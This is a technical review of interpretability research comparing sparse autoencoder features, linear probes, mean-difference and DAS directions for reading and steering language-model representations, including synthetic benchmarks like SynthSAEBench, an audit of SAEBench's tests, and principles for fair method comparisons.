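The researchers tested this on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), with one public SAE for each. The eleven tasks included capitals, languages, simple addition and the indirect-object task. They used 7,063 prompts to choose features and 1,755 others to measure effects.

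For SAE features chosen by a statistical importance test called FDFI, the gradient's prediction of the steering effect was typically 3% to 5% of the probe's. Curvature and omitted variables each contributed an amount comparable to the probe's prediction. The gap was larger for the features with the steepest probe slopes, where the probe's prediction was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect of steering.

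The gradient matched the measured effect almost exactly in that test, but any correct gradient should, because the steps were so small that they typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. Larger displacements are more informative. When the researchers added a displacement as large as the feature's highest observed activity, the gradient was still closer to the measured effect than the probe was for at least 98% of FDFI's features. At five times that size, the gradient was off by more than half for at least about two thirds of the features, although it usually remained closer than the probe.

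When the researchers removed single features, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below 50% mostly because it read only the last token, whereas the edit removed the feature at every token except the first. Many SAE features are never active at the last token, so the probe predicted no effect for these features, which counted as a wrong answer. Averaging over tokens almost eliminated these cases, but the probe still overestimated the effects and got the sign wrong for between 16% and 54% of features.

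The paper also proves that observing a model on natural texts is not, in general, enough to determine what an edit will do. Two models can give the same outputs on every observed text but respond differently when an edit moves the hidden vector in a direction in which it never varied across those texts. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay in such directions, but the researchers measured this in groups of at most eleven prompts, which can vary along at most ten directions. Almost any edit would move the vector outside that small space, so the figure is weak evidence of how unusual the edited vectors are compared with natural text in general.

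### Variable roles in code

These tests measured effects on a single answer. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, in which edits had to change how a program works while leaving it correct.

Vasson and colleagues studied the roles that variables play in code, using eleven categories from research on how people understand programs. A variable that adds up values is a gatherer, one that counts in regular steps is a stepper, and one that keeps the best value so far is a most-wanted holder. A program that analyses source code labelled the roles in 126,926 files. The researchers then trained probes on five models, including Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 9 billion.

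In the first test, a probe had to tell variables with a role from similar variables without it. In the second, it had to give a higher score to the original code than to a version that someone had edited to remove the role. The ranges cover the five models:

| What the predictor uses | AUROC, similar variables | Correct ranking, edited code |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector | 0.91 | 81–88% |
| SAE's reconstruction of it | 0.86–0.88 | 74–78% |
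| 64 SAE features | 0.85–0.88 | 72–75% |
| One SAE feature | 0.72–0.78 | 62–71% |

The SAE loses some information, and using a single feature loses much more. A simple classifier given only the characters of the code ranked 75% of the edited pairs correctly, matching the best score with 64 SAE features. The probes on the hidden vector did better but were unreliable detectors, because at their usual threshold they gave false positives on about 70% of the edited examples that no longer had the role.

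For the edits, Vasson and colleagues asked three Gemma models to solve short Python exercises. They either added an SAE feature's decoder direction at every generated token or removed that direction from the model's weights. As a control, they did the same with ten random SAE features from the same layer. These are the results of removal, pooled over all the features they chose:

| Model | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and program passed its tests |
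|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 41 of 91 | 2 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 72 of 109 | 4 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 131 of 187 | 15 |

The first column of results can make removal look more effective than it is, because a role also disappears when the model stops writing sensible code. In the smallest model, removing the feature for most-wanted holders eliminated the role every time, but so did removing at least one of the random features. When the program also had to pass its tests, the chosen features beat the random ones by only 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points for removal and 0.9 to 1.9 for addition, and all six confidence intervals included zero.

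This test was hard to pass because the smaller two models solved only 33 and 14 of the 121 exercises without any edit, leaving few working programs to preserve. Some exercises may also be difficult to solve without the role in question. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the features have nothing to do with the role, but it does mean the experiment gives no good evidence of specific control.

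Vasson and colleagues also compared probe and SAE directions at equal strength. They chose the strength using 12 exercises for each role and ruled out any that reduced the number of working programs. In 10 of the 11 combinations of model and role, the best remaining choice was not to intervene. In the other, the probe direction added the role in three of five programs and the SAE direction in four. But each produced only one program that had the role and passed its tests, as did a random direction. Five programs are far too few to rank the two methods.

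The probes and the edits were also applied at different points in the code. A variable's role often depends on code that comes after its name. Probes at the name did little better than guessing on the edited code, so Vasson and colleagues inserted another mention of the variable after the relevant line and read the hidden vector there. The edits had to be made earlier, while the model was still writing the line. A direction that represents a role after the model has processed the code need not be the one that makes it write such code.

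### SAE features chosen by their activity

Methods other than probes also show this gap between reading a property and changing it. Galeone and colleagues studied an SAE feature that was never active on real entities and usually active on invented ones, but amplifying it produced no refusals. In Vasson and colleagues' experiments, features that helped predict a role were not clearly better than random ones at changing it.

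The broadest evidence comes from another experiment in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. The researchers chose up to ten SAE features per task by several rules, then removed each set on new prompts and measured the average change in the answer's log-probability. They compared the rules in 28 combinations of model and task. One set was chosen with gradients. The table shows how often removing it had a larger effect than removing a set chosen by one of the other rules:

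| Rule for choosing the other set | Gradient set had the larger effect |
|---|---|
| Correlation between activity and output | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test on activity | 28 of 28 |
| Slope of a linear probe | 28 of 28 |
| Difference in average activity | 24 of 28 |
| FDFI | 23 of 28 |

The first two rules use only a feature's activity, not a probe, yet they did worse in every comparison. The features with the steepest probe slopes had almost no effect, partly because they were rarely active on the new prompts. Dividing each effect by the size of the edit didn't change the ranking of the first three rules.

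The gradient rule did have an advantage. It chose features for the largest combined effect, so they tended to push the answer the same way. The other rules didn't account for the direction of each feature's effect, so some of their features may have cancelled out, as happened when Tiwari and colleagues removed too many. Requiring every rule to choose features whose effects have the same sign would show how much of the difference remains.

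Not all activity-based rules fail. The advantage over FDFI was not statistically clear, and in the smaller Gemma model FDFI's sets had the larger effect on average. Tiwari and colleagues also found influential features using a mask that relied only on a probe and feature activity, and Jørgensen and Hansen steered well with features they had matched to tags by activity.

An SAE's decoder supplies a separate direction for writing, but someone still has to choose a feature that influences the output. Gradients can screen for this with little compute, since one backward pass per prompt covers every feature in the dictionary, but the final choice still needs an actual edit at the intended strength. In one example, Gemma completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that FDFI ranked first for naming a country's language raised the probability of "Turkish" only from 0.349 to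 0.353, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403 with an edit a quarter of the size.

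## Artificial data with known features, and the audit of SAEBench

Researchers don't know which features Gemma uses to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak", so they can't check an SAE's features against them. Artificial data makes this kind of check possible. Researchers choose a set of true features, generate vectors from them, train a method on the vectors alone and compare the features it finds with the true ones. This doesn't show whether a trained language model has true features in this sense.

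*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a simple test of this kind. Each artificial vector has 100 coordinates and is a weighted sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. The test covers four types of SAE, all with the right dictionary size and number of active features. TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active features for every vector, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch. JumpReLU learns an activity threshold for each feature. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct the vector from just the first part of its dictionary, which pushes general features to the front.

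When all the true features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance in the vectors but found almost none of the true features. BatchTopK, for example, matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. When a few features were common and most were rare, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. So an SAE can rebuild vectors fairly well from the wrong features, even when the data are sparse sums of directions, as SAEs assume.

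### How SynthSAEBench builds its vectors

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, made the artificial data larger and more like what researchers expect inside a language model. Their standard version has 16,384 true features in vectors of 768 coordinates. Each vector is

h = b + Σ c_i f_i

where f_i is the direction of true feature i, c_i is its strength, which is usually zero, and b is a constant.

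The generator first draws a random number for every feature and activates the feature if the number passes a threshold. The thresholds make some features common and most rare, with target rates from 0.05% to 40% of vectors. The random numbers are correlated, so some features tend to be active together.

The generator then adds a hierarchy by arranging 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is. "Golden retriever", for example, would require "dog". Features with the same parent exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" would. Finally, the generator draws the strengths and scales each child's strength by its parent's. On average, 34 features are active in a vector.

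The 16,384 directions can't all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, so they overlap, which researchers call superposition. On average, a feature has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of the smaller Gemma 2.

They recommend SAEs with only 4,096 features, because they expect real SAEs to have fewer features than the model does. Their main scores are variance explained and two measures of how well the SAE recovers the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs every decoder direction with a different true direction and averages the absolute cosines of the pairs. The F1 score treats each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature closest to its decoder direction. This score combines precision, the share of the detector's activations that are correct,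 with recall, the share of the true feature's appearances that the detector finds.

MCC therefore tests an SAE's decoder directions, and F1 tests how well its encoder detects features. Neither is a causal test, because the vectors are artificial and there is no model whose output could change.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores despite poor reconstruction, a pattern that *SAEBench* had already reported for real language models. As in earlier work, JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost equally well, and allowing more active features raised recall but lowered precision. The best F1 for any SAE was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes trained on labels for the 4,096 most common features. Supervised probes therefore detected features better than SAEs, even though every feature in this data is a direction by construction.

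The new finding is that matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of all but poor MCC and F1 scores. An ordinary SAE chooses all its active features at once, while a matching-pursuit SAE chooses them one at a time. It finds the decoder direction that best fits the vector, subtracts the vector's component along that direction, and repeats this on the remainder a fixed number of times.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of coordinates from 1,536 down to 256, which makes the true features overlap more. Variance explained fell for every type of SAE except matching pursuit, for which it rose while MCC and F1 fell. A likely reason is that a dictionary covers a smaller space more densely. Among 4,096 random directions, the one closest to a given vector has a cosine of about 0.23 with it in 256 dimensions, but only about 0.09 in 1,536. By choosing 25 directions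 in succession, matching pursuit can then rebuild much of a vector even if the dictionary doesn't contain the true features.

The ranking of the other types is less secure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* ran its own four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench and got a different order:

| SAE | Variance explained | Average best cosine with a true feature |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
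| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

These figures are for a target of 20 active features. With a target of 100, TopK still came first and Matryoshka last. The two papers used different training settings and slightly different recovery scores, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not report results for plain TopK. They found that some features in Matryoshka SAEs never become active, and changed the training to reduce this problem. So even with known features, a ranking of SAE types can depend on how carefully someone trained each one.

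### Matched features that never become active

An SAE feature with a high cosine similarity to a true feature isn't necessarily active when the true feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) tested this with a toy network that also produces an output, so that interventions have an output to change. The network compresses 32 features into 8 hidden coordinates and then reconstructs them. It learned to represent 22 of the features and dropped the other 10.

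Bal trained two TopK SAEs on the hidden vectors, a good one with 4 active features at a time and a deliberately poor one with 13. Bal matched each of the 22 true features to the SAE feature with the largest absolute cosine. The true feature counted as recovered if that cosine was at least 0.90. Bal then removed the SAE feature when the true feature was present, and added it when the true feature was absent. A match counted as inert if the SAE feature was never active in 500 samples containing only the true feature.

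| Run and SAE | Features recovered | Inert matches |
|---|---|---|
| First run, good SAE | 22 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| First run, poor SAE | about 2 of 22 | 17 of all 22 |
| Second run, good SAE | 22 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Second run, poor SAE | 18 of 22 | 3 of the 18 recovered |

Bal reports in the abstract that up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 bar were inert. That figure is 17 of all 22 matches, many of which were below the bar. In the second run, 17% of the features recovered by the poor SAE were inert, and 9% of those recovered by the good one. Bal did the second run to get exactly repeatable results and attributes the changed counts to the network reaching different weights. But the number of features the poor SAE recovered rose from about 2 to 18, so a single run is weak evidence of how common inert matches are.

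All five inert matches in the second run came from pairs of true features that point in almost exactly opposite directions. True features 1 and 8 are one such pair, and the good SAE learned a single feature for both. This feature is always active for feature 1 and never for feature 8, because SAE activities can't be negative. The absolute cosine ignores the sign, so both count as recovered.

Ignoring the sign also caused an error in Bal's first steering code, which always pushed the SAE feature in the positive direction. When the match was negative, this pushed the output below zero, and the network's last step clipped it to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0. Bal found the mistake through a test on an example with a match of −0.82. With the sign corrected, pushing the shared feature in the negative direction raised the output for feature 8 by 310 times the average change in the other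 outputs.

So these matches were inert only for reading and removal. Steering along the same direction worked very well, though it used a negative activity, which the SAE never produces. It seems more accurate to say that the SAE found feature 1 and missed feature 8, which a signed cosine would have shown. SynthSAEBench's MCC also ignores the sign, but this should matter less there because its true directions are spread out and few are likely to be opposite.

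Bal also tried the method on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy, law and beekeeping. The true directions are unknown, so Bal estimated them from mean differences between eight prompts with each concept and eight without it, and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and one of the matches was inert. A single SAE feature was the closest match for eight unrelated concepts. With so few prompts per concept, these poor results may come from errors in the estimated directions rather than from the SAE.

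### Known circuits, and what carries over to real models

InterpBench, which Gupta, Arcuschin Moreno and colleagues released in 2024, offers whole transformers with known circuits. The researchers specify an algorithm, assign each step to a part of the network, and train the network until interchange interventions have the predicted effects. The training also penalises parts outside the circuit for affecting the output. A circuit-finding method can then be scored against the known circuit.

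Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that InterpBench can't be applied directly to SAEs. Knowing which attention head carries a variable isn't enough to identify the true feature directions within that head. Training with swaps may also produce networks in which swaps work unusually cleanly, which would favour DAS over a probe or a steering direction.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a lower bound. They argue that an SAE that fails when every feature is a direction by construction has little hope of working in a language model. This argument has some force against the common excuse that SAEs fail only because real features are not directions. But artificial data can also be harder than real data. They acknowledge that they guessed the amount of overlap, the strength of the correlations and the depth of the hierarchy, and more overlap lowered the recovery scores. They also conclude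 that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and not in the assumption of linear features. Their results show that SAEs can fail even when features are linear, but not that real features are linear, so flaws in SAEs and nonlinear features could both contribute to failures in language models.

Success on artificial data is even weaker evidence. TopK SAEs recovered the features of the simple data almost perfectly but showed no visible advantage on real hidden vectors. There, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that TopK SAEs with random parts stayed competitive with fully trained ones. Artificial data is most useful for exposing ways an SAE can fail. The matching pursuit results, for example, show that an SAE can get better at reconstruction while getting worse at recovering the true features. Anyone who proposes a more flexible encoder for a real model now has to rule this out.

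### Two tests scored through probes

SAEBench evaluates SAEs on real models and includes two tests that remove SAE features. The first, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with short biographies of, for example, professors and nurses. A biased training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a linear probe trained on it learns both profession and gender. A second probe, trained to predict gender, helps to identify the SAE features that contribute most to that prediction. SCR then sets those features to zero and gives the edited vectors to the biased probe. If the edit removed gender and nothing else, the probe should do better on a balanced set with all four combinations of profession and gender.

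The score is

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a probe trained on profession − accuracy before)

Suppose the biased probe gets 60% of the professions right on the balanced set, a probe trained on profession alone gets 95%, and removing the gender features raises the biased probe's accuracy to 74%. The score is then (74 − 60) / (95 − 60) = 0.4.

The second test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), uses several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. It trains a probe for each class, chooses the SAE features that contribute most to one class, removes them, and measures the damage to every probe. If removing the accountant features lowers the accountant probe's accuracy by 20 points and the others' by 1 point on average, the score is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. (The formula printed in the SAEBench paper subtracts in the opposite order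 and would give −0.19, but the reported scores are positive.)

Both tests add the reconstruction error back and, like RAVEL, measure side effects. But they give the edited vector to a probe trained by the researcher instead of running the rest of the language model on it, so the score would be the same if the model never used gender or profession. The tests therefore measure whether a few SAE features hold the information that a probe uses. This is a causal result about the probe and may not apply to the model.

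SAEBench's version of RAVEL does run the model after a swap. It omits the reconstruction error because adding it back often lowered the score by about 0.02. As an upper reference for this task, SAEBench also trained multi-task DAS together with a mask, which scored 0.87.

### What the audit measured

In May 2026, Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, audited six of these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The audit covered SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability and two versions of sparse probing. In automated interpretability, one language model describes an SAE feature and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active. Sparse probing trains a probe on only a few SAE features. Its newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

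To measure noise, Chanin ran every test five times on the same public SAE with different random seeds. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95% level:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
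| RAVEL, average of cause and isolation | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 features removed | 0.345 | 0.039 |

For TPP with 50 features, the scores of two SAEs would have to differ by almost as much as the average score before we could tell the SAEs apart from one run of each. RAVEL's combined score is very stable even though its cause score varies between runs. The two scores that make up the combined score must therefore vary in opposite directions, which would mean that when a swap changes more answers in one run, it also causes more side effects.

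Chanin next trained four deliberately different SAEs on the smaller Gemma 2 for 1.5 billion tokens to check whether the tests could distinguish between SAEs during training. With 500 features removed, their SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, so barely trained SAEs scored higher than finished ones. SCR fell for two of the four even with 10 features removed.

A harder comparison used four similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each trained from three random starts. Only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between versions that clearly exceeded chance: the four reconstruction measures, sae-probes with one or five features, and RAVEL's combined score. For several others, including SCR with 10 features, TPP with 10, 20 or 100, and RAVEL's cause score, a different version scored best with each random start. A researcher who trained each version once and ran one of these tests would have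 picked a version mostly by luck.

The test of validity went back to artificial data. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP, and compared their rankings of the SAEs with the ranking by MCC. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real text or a real model, so this check could not include them. These are the rank correlations for the two removal tests, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

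| Test | 10 features removed | 100 removed | 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, common true features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rarer features that the SAEs should not track | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

TPP tracked quality better on features that the SAEs were not expected to contain than on features that they were expected to contain. SCR's correlation with quality had already fallen to −0.31 with 50 features removed. SAEBench's main results are for 20 removed features, which is between a setting where SCR tracks quality and one where SCR scores tend to fall as quality rises.

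Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the 4,096 most common true features, with activities that exactly matched the true ones. With 10 features removed, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR. This is probably because the number of removals is fixed. A perfect dictionary needs only one feature for the unwanted concept, so the other nine removals delete other concepts. An SAE that has split the unwanted concept into ten features would lose less from the same edit. The penalty on clean dictionaries should grow with the number of removals, which fits the negative correlations.

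Sparse probing did much better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for features that the SAEs were at least partly expected to contain. But it couldn't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 features, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six. When Chanin changed the settings of SynthSAEBench, SCR's correlation at 10 features ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, and nobody knows which settings are closest to a language model. But the case against the two removal tests doesn't depend on artificial data alone, since the falling scores came from a real model.

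The audit leaves researchers who want a causal test with few options. The sparse-probing tests read features without changing them. Of the measures based on interventions, only RAVEL's combined score had low noise and separated similar SAEs, but whether it tracks an SAE's true quality is untested. The audit also weakens part of the argument that SynthSAEBench resembles real models. That argument relies on Matryoshka SAEs doing well in SAEBench, and two of the tests they did well in were SCR and TPP.

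### Random networks and random dictionaries

A network with random weights hasn't learned any concepts, so it should score low on a test of learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on both random and trained Pythia models of many sizes. In many settings, the two sets of SAEs had similar scores for automated interpretability and reconstruction. They conclude that high scores on these metrics don't guarantee that an SAE found features the model learned and uses.

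SAEBench repeated the comparison on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia with more tests. SAEs from the trained model did clearly better on sparse probing and SCR, and slightly better on automated interpretability. The SAEs from the random model scored higher on TPP.

SAEBench warns against reading much into the TPP result, because the probes start from a lower accuracy in the random model. Probes on the random model's full hidden vectors reached 84%, compared with 94% in the trained model. A probe can do this well without any learned computation in the network because a random network still passes on information about which words are in the text, and the words alone often reveal someone's profession or the topic of an article. An intervention scored by such a probe can succeed for the same reason.

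Random dictionaries are a different control, because the model is a trained one and only the SAE is partly random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concludes from its frozen SAEs that RAVEL can't certify learned features. The detailed scores support a narrower conclusion. These are the RAVEL scores for BatchTopK SAEs, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Gemma 2, layer 12 | Gemma 2, layer 19 | Llama 3, layer 16 |
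|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

At layer 12, training both the encoder and decoder freely clearly worked better than fixing either one. At the other two sites, every score was close to 0.5, about what an intervention that does nothing would get. None of the SAEs worked well there, so their similar scores don't show that random directions work as well as learned ones.

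The version that did match full training was also less random than its description suggests. Its decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but a direction at that limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start. Since unrelated directions in Gemma are almost perpendicular, a decoder direction can still learn to align substantially with a feature it was unrelated to at the start. When the minimum cosine was 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, the RAVEL score was 0.68. So the experiment shows that RAVEL doesn't require decoder directions to match the model's features closely, but not that it gives full credit to directions unrelated to them.

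### ICA Lens

SAEBench's tests can also be run on dictionaries that are not SAEs. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran them on independent component analysis (ICA), a much older method. ICA first removes the correlations between coordinates and gives every direction equal variance. It then rotates the result until the values along each axis are as far from a bell curve as possible. A mixture of independent quantities is usually closer to a bell curve than its parts, so the axes tend to line up with the parts.

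ICA needs no labels and takes little compute to fit. Liu and Han used a million hidden vectors per layer, whereas each SAE in Gemma Scope was trained on at least 4 billion tokens. The main difficulty was getting the algorithm to converge on real hidden vectors, which they solved mostly by first scaling every vector to the same length. ICA finds at most one component per coordinate of the hidden vector, far fewer than the number of features in an SAE.

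ICA also reads and writes with different directions. In the two-coordinate example, ordinary ICA would ideally recover the variable c and the noise n as separate components, since they are independent and c takes only two values. It would then read c with the probe's direction and write it along the mean difference. These two directions together gave the right answer in every test. A language model's hidden vectors probably mix more independent parts than they have coordinates, so ICA may not have this advantage there.

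Liu and Han compared ICA with public SAEs on GPT-2 small, the smaller Gemma 2 and a 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. In sparse probing, ICA was competitive with the SAEs and clearly better than principal components. In TPP, ICA outperformed the SAEs when the test removed a small or medium number of features, but the SAEs matched or outperformed it when the test removed more.

The sparse-probing result is more trustworthy than the TPP result. Liu and Han cite Chanin's warning about TPP and advise against relying on it alone. Also, removing 20 ICA components isn't equivalent to removing 20 features from an SAE with 16,000. The components are a much larger share of their dictionary, and each may carry more of the hidden vector. Comparing the methods at equal damage to the other probes, or at equal edit size, would show whether ICA's components separate the classes better or just remove more at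 a time.

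## What a fair comparison holds equal

Six of the tests covered so far compare several kinds of representation by intervening on them. They differ in which methods they entered and in what they did to the hidden vector:

| Test | Intervention | Probe | Mean difference | DAS | SAE | Random control | Other entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalGym | Swapping along one direction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Random direction | LDA, k-means, first principal component |
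| RAVEL | Swapping a set of features | Adversarial version | No | Yes | Yes | No | Principal components, masking on coordinates |
| MIB | Swapping a set of features | No | No | Yes | Yes | Added later by others | Principal components, masking on coordinates |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Adding a direction, or raising a feature | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Two lenses, ReFT-r1, prompting |
| AxBench | Adding a direction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | ReFT-r1, principal component, fine-tuning, prompting |
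| SAEBench | Removing features; swapping in one test | No | No | As a reference in one test | Yes | SAEs from a random model | None |

No single test compared a probe, a mean difference, DAS and an SAE. DAS had a higher raw score than the mean difference in CausalGym, and the mean difference beat SAE features in AxBench, but these results don't show that DAS would beat SAE features at steering. CausalGym swaps activation values between inputs, while AxBench adds a vector to the activations, and a ranking found with one intervention doesn't carry over to the other. For example, the probe ranks above the mean difference in CausalGym and below it in AxBench.

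Even within a single test, a method can come first for reasons that have little to do with the representation it found.

### Labels that match the score

DAS is trained to optimize nearly the same quantity that CausalGym, RAVEL and MIB use to score it. Mueller and colleagues say it is no surprise that DAS does best, and they treat its score as a "skyline" for comparing unsupervised methods. That seems right, because when DAS and an SAE are ranked as rivals, the gap between their scores reflects differences in training as well as representation.

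Giving every method the same number of examples doesn't make a comparison fair if only some of them train on the outcome being tested. In CausalGym, Arora and colleagues gave every method the same number of examples, but the probe learned only from the class of each sentence, while DAS also learned from the model's answer after each swap. The same bias shows up in steering. Bhalla and colleagues found that, at a given edit size, the two lenses generally succeeded more often than every other method except ReFT-r1, which they could test only on Gemma. ReFT-r1 was the only direction in that comparison trained to make the model write about the concept.

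### How many dimensions an edit may change

Swapping a large subspace can move a variable partly by copying much of the source. If the subspace is random and has k of the hidden vector's d dimensions, the swap transfers on average k/d of the squared distance between the source and the base. In the smaller Gemma 2, where d is 2,304, a random subspace with 16 dimensions transfers 0.7% of the squared distance. MIB's DAS subspace for the answer letter has half as many dimensions as the hidden vector, and a random subspace of that size transfers half.

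*RAVEL* varied how many features each method swapped, from about 1% to about 50% of them. Swapping more features generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score. A test that measures only cause would therefore favour the method with the largest subspace.

But the same percentage gives different sizes for different methods. In RAVEL, 1% is about 41 dimensions for DAS but 164 features for the SAE. Half of the SAE's dictionary is 8,192 decoder directions, enough to span all 4,096 coordinates of the hidden vector. Feature counts aren't comparable either, because most SAE features are inactive on both inputs and swapping them changes nothing. A more comparable measure would collect the edits h' − h over many inputs and count the dimensions they span.

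Limiting every method to one dimension has the opposite fault, because it suits a probe but penalises an SAE that has split a variable over ten features. In MIB's circuit track, Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each circuit-finding method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and taking the area under the resulting curve. They don't do this in the variable track, but a similar curve for featurizers would show whether one method is better at every size or only at the size chosen for the comparison.

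### Who chooses the site

The tests also search for the best site differently. CausalGym and MIB search over token positions within each layer, whereas *RAVEL* fixes the position, tries every layer, and reports each method's highest score on the test data.

Choosing a method's layer by its score on the test data inflates that score. If 32 layers were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the highest-scoring layer would appear about two standard errors better than it is. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden vectors, so the real inflation is probably smaller. But the inflation is larger for methods with noisier scores, which can change the ranking. The remedy is to choose the layer on separate data and give every method the same number of tries.

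SAEs are at a further disadvantage because each site needs its own trained SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss CLaS-Bench, a benchmark in which methods have to make Llama 3.1 reply in a chosen language. A mean difference taken directly from hidden vectors scored 84.5, while one taken from SAE features scored 42.3. But the selected settings used layer 20 for the first and layer 25 for the second. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the gap can't be attributed to the SAE's features, because the methods differed in available layers and in selection. Both methods also used a strength of 5, but the same multiplier doesn't give edits of the same size when the vectors differ.

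### The effort behind a chosen feature

An SAE supplies thousands of candidate features, and its score depends on who searches them and how. Jørgensen and Hansen used a supervised procedure to choose and label features, and got much better steering from public SAEs than Wu and colleagues had. They also found evidence, contrary to earlier work, that this may not require a very sparse SAE. If so, sparsity is another setting to tune when choosing among public SAEs, and a comparison has to count that choice as part of the search.

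A search through many features will find some that look good by chance. If a researcher ranks 16,384 features by a noisy score and none is related to the property, the best one will still look about four standard errors better than average. Testing it on new data removes this apparent advantage. A single random feature is too weak a control, though, because it wasn't the best of many. A better control is a dictionary of random directions searched with the same labels and procedure, as in the tests with frozen SAEs.

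A fair comparison also requires effort on the baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues, in work that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, compared ordinary probes with probes on SAE features that combined information across all of a text's tokens. The SAE probes' apparent advantage shrank once the ordinary probes could combine tokens too. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a design that would separate these influences by pairing each of several dictionaries with the same selection rules and the same rules for when to intervene. The design also includes probes and direct steering directions, with equal labels and tuning budgets.

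The choice of concepts can favour SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues picked topics for which the SAEs had labelled features and the lenses had tokens, and AxBench drew its concepts from SAE labels. Neither study shows how often an SAE would have a feature for a concept chosen without looking at its features.

### Two ways to match strength

A strength of 5 means something different for every direction, and tuning a separate strength for each feature, as Jørgensen and Hansen did, adds another search. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) describes two ways to make edits comparable, both of which start by running every method at many strengths.

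One way to compare two methods fairly is to match their effect on the target behaviour. The researcher picks settings at which both methods change that behaviour equally often, then compares how large each edit was and how much it harmed other abilities. Another way is to match the size of the edit at each token, relative to the length of the hidden vector. The researcher then compares how much each method changed the target behaviour and how much it harmed other abilities.

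An invented example shows how the two can pick different winners. Suppose that effect and harm both grow in proportion to the size of the edit:

| Method and edit size | Target behaviour changed | Accuracy lost on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| A at 0.30 | 60% | 12 points |
| B at 0.30 | 40% | 4 points |
| B at 0.45 | 60% | 6 points |

A has the larger effect when both changes are the same size, but when they are scaled to have the same effect, B reduces accuracy half as much as A does. Someone who wants to use the model afterwards would therefore prefer B, while A would be preferable for finding where the model is most sensitive.

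If we ignore harm and consider only effect and edit size, matching methods by size and matching them by effect give the same ranking as long as one method's curve is always above the other's. The rankings can differ when the curves cross. This could happen in practice, because Bhalla and colleagues found that success rises with edit size and then levels off. A method that rises quickly but levels off at 50% does better with small edits but can't reach a target of 80%. A comparison should therefore show the whole curve rather than a single matched point.

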